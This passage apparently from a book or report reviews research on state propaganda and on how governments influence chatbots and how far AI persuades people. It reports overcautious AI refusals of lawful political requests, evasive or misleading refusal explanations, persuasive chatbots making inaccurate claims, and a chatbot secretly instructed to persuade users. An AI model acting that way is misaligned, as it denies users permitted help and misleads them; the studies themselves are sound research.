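Kern and Hainmueller found that watching Western television made East Germans more satisfied with their regime. They estimated the effect by dividing the difference in satisfaction between Dresden and other areas by the difference in the share of people who watched. For example, if satisfaction were 4 points higher outside Dresden and the share who watched were 80 percentage points higher, the effect would be 4 ÷ 0.8, or 5 points. They suggest that people used Western television mainly for entertainment, which made life under communism more bearable.

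Respondents may have hidden their real opinions from a state institute, but this would distort the comparison only if people in Dresden were more honest than people elsewhere. Kern and Hainmueller also found that applications to leave the country were more common in areas without Western television. People could lose their jobs for applying, so the applications are better evidence of discontent than answers to a questionnaire. Dresden may still have differed from other places in some way unrelated to television.

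### China's new textbooks

China's government provided a cleaner test of schooling when it introduced a new high-school curriculum in different provinces in different years, starting in 2004. Davide Cantoni, Yuyu Chen and colleagues studied the change in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). Officials had said in advance which political views the new textbooks should encourage, so the researchers could check whether students had adopted them. They surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had started high school just before the change with those from the same province who had started just after. Because the date varied by province, they could separate the effect of the textbooks from anything that affected all students born in a particular year.

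Students who had used the new books had a more favourable view of how China is governed. They were more likely to trust officials and to think of China as democratic, and they were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence on whether they behaved differently was mixed.

Some students may have given the answer they thought the authorities wanted. But both groups had grown up in the same political system and were at the same university, so this should have affected them about equally, unless the new books were better at teaching students which answer to give. Peking University students had also done extremely well in exams that tested this material, so they had probably studied it more closely than most teenagers. Since the Chinese government is still in power, nobody knows how much of the students' trust in it would survive its fall.

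### Which beliefs changed, and which lasted

The best evidence of lasting change comes from schools and upbringing, while the evidence on adults is weaker and more mixed. Hitler's speeches won few votes, and radio mainly strengthened views that listeners already held. But the comparison is unfair because the children had years of lessons and no alternative source, whereas the adults heard an hour-long speech or a five-week broadcast campaign. Nobody has compared children and adults who received the same amount of the same propaganda. A regime that wanted converts would still have reason to start with school software, because it would have a captive audience for a decade.

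The German studies also found lasting attitudes about Jews and the welfare state, but not lasting devotion to the rulers who had promoted those attitudes. A person can go on disliking a minority without encouragement from the government. Devotion to a ruler is harder to sustain after he has lost a war or bankrupted the country, because his claims about himself were partly predictions, and people have seen them fail.

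Loyalty did not disappear at once, though. When the American occupation authorities surveyed Germans in the late 1940s, around half of those questioned said that National Socialism had been a good idea, badly carried out. This view was more than a prejudice left over from school, even if it was not a wish for Hitler's return. The presence of foreign armies and, later, a prosperous democracy probably also helped prevent a revival.

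Propaganda can have the same uneven effect while a regime is in power. For *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (2022), Daniel Mattingly and Elaine Yao showed Chinese people nationalist clips from television dramas, social media and the news. A war drama about heroic resistance to Japan is typical of such soft propaganda. The clips made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and some of the hostility lasted up to a week. But viewers did not think any better of the government's performance and were no less willing to protest against it.

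### Propaganda without belief

Official praise of Hafez al-Assad, who ruled Syria from 1971 until 2000, included the implausible claim that he was the country's leading pharmacist. The political scientist Lisa Wedeen lived in Syria and interviewed people about Assad's personality cult for *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999). She concluded that many Syrians did not believe the cult's claims, and that the regime needed them only to act as if they revered him.

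In one of her stories, an officer ordered his soldiers to describe their dreams. All but one reported a vision of the leader's glory. The remaining soldier said he had dreamed of the officer's mother working as a prostitute, and he was beaten and discharged. The other soldiers' dreams were obviously invented, and the officer must have known it, but by inventing them the men showed one another that they would obey.

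On this account, absurd claims are useful to a ruler because only obedience explains why people repeat them when officials ask, whereas people who repeat a plausible claim might simply agree with it. Taking part also makes people slightly complicit. They have trouble finding out who shares their doubts, because everyone in the country is engaged in preference falsification, publicly professing views they may not hold.

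Wedeen's evidence comes from conversations, jokes, films and cartoons, so it cannot show what share of Syrians were pretending. The cult was also backed by violence. In 1982 Assad's forces killed thousands of people while crushing an uprising in the city of Hama. Without that memory, refusing to praise him would have seemed much less dangerous.

Haifeng Huang, another political scientist, offered a more general explanation in *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), arguing that a government can use propaganda to show its strength. Filling every newspaper, classroom and street with official slogans takes more money and organisation than a weak government has. People who see the slogans may not believe them, but they can tell that the government is strong enough to put them there.

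An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that discouraging protest is worth 10 to any government. A massive propaganda campaign costs a strong government 6 and a weak one 15, because the weak one has to pay for cooperation that the strong one can command. The strong government gains 4 by running the campaign, while the weak one would lose 5 and does not try. In general, the signal works when:

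cost to a strong government < value of deterring protest < cost to a weak government

Suppose a citizen thinks a protest would have a 40 percent chance of success against a weak government and a 5 percent chance against a strong one. She thinks the two kinds of government are equally likely, so she puts the overall chance at 22.5 percent. She is willing to join if the chance is at least 20 percent, so she plans to protest. After seeing the government's propaganda campaign, she concludes that the government is strong, lowers her estimate to 5 percent and stays at home, even though her opinion of the government has not improved.

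Huang found some support for this among Chinese university students, who must take political education courses. Students who knew more of the official material were not more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to think it could keep control and less willing to take part in dissent. This is only a correlation, and cautious students might both study harder and avoid protests.

*The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018) tested the idea more directly, using survey experiments in China that randomly assigned who saw hard propaganda. Seeing it made people think worse of the government but also made them less willing to protest. A regime that relies on such messages may therefore discourage protest in the short term while losing legitimacy. However, the experiments measured what people said about protesting rather than whether they did it, and a few minutes of exposure in a survey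 is very different from a lifetime of propaganda.

Language models could let weak governments produce slogans and articles as easily as strong ones, with almost no effort. Citizens would then learn nothing about a government's strength from how many it produces. A government might still have to keep producing them, because stopping would look like weakness. But signals that machines had not made easier to produce, such as getting an entire factory to attend a rally, would be more convincing.

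### Telling belief from intimidation

A cheering crowd looks the same whether its members believe the propaganda, pretend to, or think resistance is hopeless. Researchers can still tell these apart to some extent, because belief and intimidation should leave different evidence.

| What to look at | If people believe | If people are intimidated |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that nobody can trace to them | Close to what they say in public | Much less favourable |
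| Opinion of the government's merits | Improves after propaganda | Stays the same or gets worse |
| Opinion of its ability to crush protest | Need not change | Rises after propaganda |
| Where propaganda has most effect | Where people already sympathise | Where police and informers are most active |
| Attitudes after the regime falls | Fade slowly | Change almost at once |

Fear of the regime can't explain the antisemitism that Voigtländer and Voth measured. By 1996 the Nazis had been gone for half a century, and social pressure in Germany encouraged people to hide such views, so the surveys probably undercounted them. East Germans' preference for a large state also persisted after nobody could enforce it. The Chinese textbook study is less conclusive, because its students still live under the government they were asked about.

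Even voluntary acts can be misleading evidence of belief. Most of the Germans who denounced Jews were not forced to, which suggests belief, but some of them wanted a neighbour's flat or had an old grudge. The rise in denunciations where radio reception was good is more informative than any single denunciation, since greed and grudges should have been about as common where reception was poor.

If turnout falls because a party's opponents stop voting, and the party's own support does not grow, as in the areas Hitler visited in 1930, the party has probably frightened people rather than convinced them. Researchers cannot tell contented citizens from frightened ones by asking only whether they would protest. They can also ask, as Huang did, whether people think the government is good and, separately, whether they think it is strong.

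Assad's son Bashar, who inherited the presidency and the cult, lost power in December 2024. Researchers can now ask Syrians what they thought of the cult without the old security services listening. They will need to interpret the answers carefully, because people who once admired a fallen ruler have good reason to say they were only pretending.

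## How does a government's narrative get into an AI system?

A government that wants a chatbot to repeat its official narrative can influence that one system at any of five points, rather than instructing thousands of editors and teachers as a propaganda ministry had to. The table lists these points in the order they arise as a company builds and runs a chatbot.

| Route | Who controls it | What users can see |
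|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer chooses the text, but governments affect what there is to choose from | Nothing, since most developers keep their data secret |
| Post-training | The developer, under whatever rules its government sets | Very little, because a slanted answer looks like any other |
| Guardrails | The developer or the company running the service | A refusal, but not the real reason for it |
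| Instructions added at deployment | Whoever runs the chatbot | Usually nothing, unless the answers suddenly change |
| Sources from the web | Publishers, search engines and the developer | Links, if the chatbot provides them |

### Training data

Developers take much of their training text from the public web, so a government that publishes a great deal and censors everyone else changes what they collect, even if it has never considered AI. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues ran six studies to test whether this affects the answers people get from AI systems. Most of the studies concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripted articles to print.

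The first study looked for this material in CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from a huge archive of web pages. The researchers had about 530,000 newspaper articles traceable to government scripts, and another 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents for ones that shared many five-word sequences with these articles, and found about 3.1 million, or 1.64 percent. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword.

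Waight and colleagues report 41 times as many pages matching state text as pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The comparison is a little unfair, because it counts copies of state text on any site but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they looked for copies of both, the ratio was still 12 to 1. Only 12 percent of the pages matching state text came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would keep most of the material.

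Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first half and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if changing fewer than 40 percent of the characters would turn the continuation into the real ending. Five GPT and Claude models had memorised between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, which was at least as high as the rate for common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages.

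Those five models were out of date by the time the paper appeared, so the team tested ten newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports that newer and larger models had memorised more. The measured increase may be partly due to the stricter instructions the researchers gave the newer models to continue the text without comment.

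A model can memorise a phrase without its other answers changing. To test whether scripted articles change those answers, the researchers used Llama 2, a fairly small model from Meta with very little Chinese in its training data. They gave separate copies extra training on scripted articles, on other state-controlled news about similar subjects, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the same direction. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

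This is the paper's best evidence that state media can change a model's answers, but it may exaggerate the size of the effect. Text used late in training tends to affect a model more than earlier text, and the scripted articles came last. In a commercial model's training data, they would be mixed in with everything else.

The extra training had its strongest effect on answers in Chinese. If commercial models had been trained on the same material, their answers should also be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this by putting the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translating the answers. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer was which, judged the one originally in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance. When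 AI models did the judging, the figure was higher for larger models, at 88 percent for Claude Opus and 69 percent for the smaller Claude Sonnet.

The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example from the team's work. ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition.

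The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its national language. Where the press had little freedom, models tended to give more favourable answers about the government in the local language than in English. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little or were slightly harsher in the local language. The researchers later repeated the test with GPT-5.5 on 38 countries and found the same pattern, as they report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

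None of these comparisons is conclusive on its own. For example, people who write in Chinese might think better of China's government than people who write in English, even without any state coordination. Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results could have other explanations, but argue that influence through training data best explains all six. They have no evidence that any government intended this effect, though they expect governments to attempt it in future. A developer could hide the gap between languages by secretly translating every question into English, but the model would still have been trained on the state's text.

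A user who asks in only one language cannot notice the slant. The answer comes without a source, often from an American company with no obvious reason to flatter Beijing. This apparent independence should make it more convincing than the same words in a party newspaper, as it would for praise from clergy whom a ruler secretly controls. This does not show that such answers change people's views.

### Post-training and the law

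Only the developer can carry out post-training, so a government that wants to use it needs some power over the developer. China's government has that power by law. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Under these rules, AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Developers must use lawful training data, and must screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal output. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and register the algorithm before releasing the service to the public. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia.

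The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also checks how the models behave. From April to July 2025 it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". The regulator said the campaign led the developer BaiChuan to stop using questionable data sources and companies such as 360 to get better at blocking politically sensitive content. The law therefore affects training data and guardrails as well as post-training.

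Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, on subjects such as protests and dissidents, and repeated each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

A false answer may not alert users that something is missing, as a refusal does. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, which are also Chinese, were within the American range at about 8 percent. Some errors may occur because a model can't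 learn much about a man whom censors have removed from the web.

A censored web is probably not the whole explanation for the refusals. If it were, Chinese models should refuse mainly when people ask in Chinese. They did refuse more in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The two groups also differed much less on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply less capable or more cautious about everything. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the rules took effect, refused least, though its academic origins might also explain that. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation is probably an important cause but that their comparison cannot prove it. Another limitation is that seven of their nine models date from 2023.

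The US government has tried to influence developers as a customer. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order's main example of an ideology that distorts answers is diversity, equity and inclusion. It covers only what agencies buy, and companies can meet part of it by disclosing documents such as the instructions they give their models. This influence is much weaker than China's power to keep a service off the market. However, the administration has some say over what counts as neutral, and a company might find it easier to adjust the model everyone uses than to maintain a separate one for the government.

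### Guardrails

On Chinese social media, censors have often tolerated harsh criticism of the government while deleting posts that could lead people to act together. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether Chinese language models make the same distinction. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, covering every combination of 18 topics, three settings (China, a foreign democracy and an invented place), two stances (supporting or opposing the government) and two activities (expressing an opinion or organising other people).

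Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests about China, but 24 percent of those about a foreign democracy and 29 percent of those about an invented place. The requests differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Kimi, for example, planned a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in China.

The models also refused more often when the user wanted to organise people. The table gives their refusal rates across all three settings.

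| The request | Express an opinion | Organise other people |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The models were less willing to help organise people in support of the government than to help someone criticise it. This suggests that the guardrails reflect a fear of any independent organisation, as one would expect from Przeworski's argument, rather than only a concern for the government's reputation. However, organising something with no political content raised the refusal rate by only eight points.

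Still, the models refused 42 percent of requests for simple criticism, much more than the research on social media would suggest. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly classified about 95 percent of the criticism as harmless in this sense, and the fourth sometimes refused to classify. The developers may be cautious because they expect a forbidden answer to cause more trouble than an unnecessary refusal. This caution hurts the ruler, who can learn about corrupt officials and failing policies from people's complaints.

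When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models evaded more requests without refusing them outright. They did things like refer the user to official channels or give heavily qualified help in 23 percent of political answers, compared with 2 percent in English. Users may not realise that they have run into a guardrail, and a study that counts only refusals will miss these cases. Refusals can also leave falsehoods uncorrected. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time, mostly because they often declined to answer, compared with 24 percent for ten Western chatbots.

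Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the refusals came from deliberate rules or from something the models picked up in training. In a broader comparison, the Chinese models seemed more likely than the American ones to single out political requests for refusal over other harmful ones. But with only eight models, the difference could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two American models. The American models also treated China differently, refusing 23 percent of requests about it and none about a foreign democracy.

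The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found something similar for other countries. The Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders, using English and an Australian internet address. According to Fortune (2026), the models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. On average they refused 34 percent of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which restrict political speech, compared with 14 percent of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Claude would write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles III but not against the king of Thailand.

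The explanations users received were unreliable. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, even though the request came from Australia. Other models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then criticised the leaders of freer countries when asked.

The Oversight Board could not determine whether the cause was training data, cautious post-training or deliberate restrictions. Some of the caution may be meant to protect users, since a flyer about the king can get someone in Thailand imprisoned. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, they often mentioned safety and legal risks and did not praise the government. But a ruler benefits whatever the motive, because a law against insulting him can discourage criticism even where it doesn't apply, and he doesn't have to ask an AI company for anything.

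### Instructions added at deployment

Whoever runs a chatbot can change its standing instructions in minutes, which is much quicker and cheaper than retraining the model. Users may learn of a change only from its effects. Waight and colleagues mention a 2025 case in which xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic.

A government can also run its own chatbot. On 29 September 2026, Trump launched one on America.gov to help people find federal information and services. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on the first day, users asked it whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won. The chatbot answered that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. The next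 day, it answered the same question by saying that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections".

Nobody outside the government has established why the answer changed. The White House said only that the site would continue to be updated. An instruction or filter could have changed the answer overnight, so either is more likely than retraining. Officials may have wanted to stop the chatbot from contradicting the president, or they may have decided that a government service should stay out of electoral disputes, as civil servants usually do. The chatbot still contradicted Trump on at least one other subject. When asked whether inflation under Joe Biden had been the worst ever, it answered no and cited official statistics, so any attempt to bring it into line with the president was incomplete.

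The change attracted attention because Democratic politicians had already shared the earlier answers. If the chatbot had declined to discuss the election from the start, fewer people would have noticed the refusal.

### Sources from the web

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a new article can affect their answers without any change to the model. FDD (2026), a memo from an American think tank, notes that prominent Western outlets often charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. State media are usually free to read, so chatbots often send users to them instead.

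For *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots, in five languages, about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reported that the problem persisted in July 2026. Users can at least see these links and check them. A chatbot may also cite a Russian article to correct it, so a citation doesn't necessarily show agreement.

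In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) checked separately whether an answer agreed with a known Kremlin narrative, whether it gave the Kremlin's view without correcting it, and whether it cited a propaganda outlet. They put 6,000 questions, based on Russian propaganda and on ordinary news about Ukraine, to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), they report that fewer than 10 percent of answers agreed with the propaganda, even when the question was about a story the Kremlin was promoting. The rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

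Greene and Shapiro think earlier studies exaggerated the problem mainly because they asked too few questions. A handful of questions could make an estimate too high if researchers picked them because they expected problematic answers, but a small sample does not do so by itself.

A smaller test also had fairly reassuring results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each of 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Six popular chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They were less likely than a page of ordinary search results to leave a false story unchallenged. The AI summaries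 above search results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories.

### Why chatbots can reject propaganda and still favour a government

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Waight and colleagues, because the studies measured different things. Greene and Shapiro, like NPR, looked for agreement with particular propaganda stories. Waight and colleagues asked which of two answers was more favourable, and both answers could be accurate.

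The 75.3 percent in the Chinese comparison shows that the slant is common, but not how large it is. Suppose researchers score answers from 0 to 100 for how favourable they are to a government. Every English answer scores 40, while 75 percent of the local-language answers score 42 and the rest score 38. Judges who noticed even small differences would rate the local answer more favourable 75 percent of the time, although the average gap is only one point and no answer need contain a falsehood.

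The subjects also differed. Fact-checkers can investigate who shelled a monastery, and a chatbot with web access can find their report. No fact-check can settle whether a country's leaders govern well, so the general tone of the training text has more influence on the answer.

Language probably matters most. NPR asked its questions in English, and neither Moscow nor Beijing controls most of what people publish in English. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that 11 AI tools, tested on the same ten pro-China falsehoods in both languages, repeated them 33 percent of the time in Mandarin and 24 percent in English. NewsGuard attributes the difference to the sources and systems the tools rely on in each language. Euronews (2026) reports that in a study of the war in Ukraine, the likelihood of disinformation also depended on the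 language of the question.

The supply of reliable sources could explain both sets of results. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's own test, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did.

A regime would find it easier to influence what chatbots tell its own citizens than what they tell foreigners, because at home it can suppress independent reporting and license only the chatbots that follow its rules. Its influence would also reach some people abroad, because emigrants who ask questions in their first language could get answers more favourable to the regime, even from a foreign company's chatbot.

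## How far can AI persuade people, and how long does it last?

A government that can shape what chatbots say still has to change what people think. Most experiments on AI persuasion use a similar method. People rate their agreement with a statement, usually from 0 to 100, talk with a chatbot for a few minutes, then rate it again. Researchers randomly assign them to a chatbot that argues for the statement or one that discusses something unrelated, so the difference between the two groups' final ratings shows how much the argument persuaded people.

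### Conspiracy theories and elections

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment on 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants explained what they believed and why, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to their particular reasons. Their belief fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later. Their belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too. Many psychologists had thought that evidence would do little to change conspiracy beliefs because those beliefs met emotional needs. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the chatbot's claims true and none false. The experiment therefore showed that AI could use good evidence to talk people out of a mistake, which is not usually the aim of state propaganda.

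Hause Lin and colleagues next tested whether chatbots could sway voters in elections. In the US study, described in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters less. The pro-Harris chatbot's effect was about four times that of television-style adverts that researchers had tested in earlier campaigns. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. On a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political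 Beliefs?*

The American result was probably smallest because voters had been hearing about Trump for a decade, but had heard much less about psychedelics. Opinions of a ruler whose portrait has been displayed everywhere for twenty years would probably be hard to change for the same reason.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study, in which almost 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out which changes made AI more persuasive.

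| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training by the developer (two versions of GPT-4o) | 3.5 |
| Post-training for persuasion, on models anyone can download | 2.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, on commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

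To make models more persuasive, the researchers used about 56,000 earlier conversations to build a model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small free model from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a poor government could afford to use the same method.

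Post-training made the largest difference, but all the successful methods led the chatbot to make more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Instructions to give facts worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Lin's team also found that their chatbots became much less persuasive when they could not use facts.

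In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by slowing the AI down. They first compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for weeks. The AI won by 4.6 points. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with debaters, who had received extra coaching since the first test. Shorter replies also made the conversation less enjoyable, so the number of claims may not explain the whole difference.

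Personal tailoring mattered surprisingly little. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A regime with a file on every citizen might therefore gain little by feeding the files to a chatbot, although these experiments used facts like age and party, not years of private messages. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for conversation over a fixed message, but in the much larger British study, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word text.

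### Persuasion and accuracy

The most persuasive models were often the least accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot combining every effective method would move people by 16 points on average, or 26 points if they initially disagreed, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

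The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Chatbots probably make false claims because they have to keep producing claims and run out of true ones.

But in the contest with the debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite later work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories, the reverse of what Costello's team had done. A regime with a weak case could therefore still use this method, especially if it had silenced the journalists who might check the claims.

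### Persuasion in ordinary use

All these people had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, usually for money. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of this second group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

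| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

A standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally differ, which allows comparisons between studies that used different scales. In nine trials where AI argued against conspiracy theories, belief in them fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Compared with that average, the open conversation had a fairly typical effect and the hidden persuasion had a tiny one.

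The hidden persuasion failed partly because basic income rarely came up. Four in ten users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news to the home page. When the chatbot brought it up, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

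Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that this could drive users away. A government that licenses only chatbots that follow its rules has less reason to worry about losing users, because they have no better chatbot to switch to. It could also make openly persuasive conversations compulsory, for example as homework. The experiment is therefore less reassuring about a state that controls the schools than about a company secretly adjusting its chatbot.

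### How quickly the effect fades

About a third of the effect in Lin's American experiment remained after a month, as did 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect in the large British study. The effect faded more slowly when Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, with 60 percent remaining after three weeks.

The debating study had a much longer follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months (median ten), and 2,782 people rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14 percent of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the 14 percent is rough. Still, politeness towards the researchers is unlikely to explain an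 opinion that someone repeats most of a year later.

Broader values may also shift for a while. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that people who talked with a model built to favour strict moral duties became more inclined to judge by duty themselves. At a later check, this inclination had weakened but was still stronger than before the conversation. People whose model favoured judging actions by their consequences also moved towards its view, and their shift did not weaken significantly. Each group had only about 60 people, so the difference may be due to chance.

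### What repeated conversations might add up to

A regime would not stop at one conversation. Suppose that each one moves a person's opinion by 10 points and that 40 percent of any change remains a month later, which is close to the British figure. The first conversation moves her 10 points, and after a month 4 are left. The second brings her to 14, of which 5.6 are left a month later, and the third brings her to 15.6. If *d* is the effect of one conversation and *r* is the share that remains after a month, the total just after the *n*th conversation is a geometric sum:

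d + dr + dr² + … + drⁿ⁻¹ = d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

As *n* grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches d ÷ (1 − r), here 10 ÷ 0.6, or 16.7 points. Her shift would then fall to 6.7 points before each new conversation and return to 16.7 after it. On these assumptions, a lifetime of monthly conversations moves her only slightly further than three would, and the effect disappears within a few months if the conversations stop.

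But in the long follow-up, opinions seem to slip back quickly at first and then much more slowly. If 60 percent of the remaining effect vanished every month, only about 0.01 percent would be left after ten months, not 14 percent. The last column below therefore assumes that 14 percent of each conversation's effect never fades, and that the rest fades fast enough to leave 40 percent in total after one month.

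| Monthly conversations | Total if everything keeps fading | Total if 14% is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 16.2 |
| 6 | 16.6 | 20.7 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 29.1 |

A small permanent share of the effect makes a large difference over a year. If the sum continued for five years, the total would be an absurd 96 points on a 100-point scale, so real effects would have to level off well before that.

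One reason is that the figures in both columns depend on the tenth conversation working as well as the first. If people respond to new information, a chatbot that repeats last month's arguments should persuade them less, and it will eventually run out of plausible new ones. People who already mostly agree have less room to move, and in the debating study the AI's advantage over humans was smaller among them. Others may get bored or annoyed and stop paying attention.

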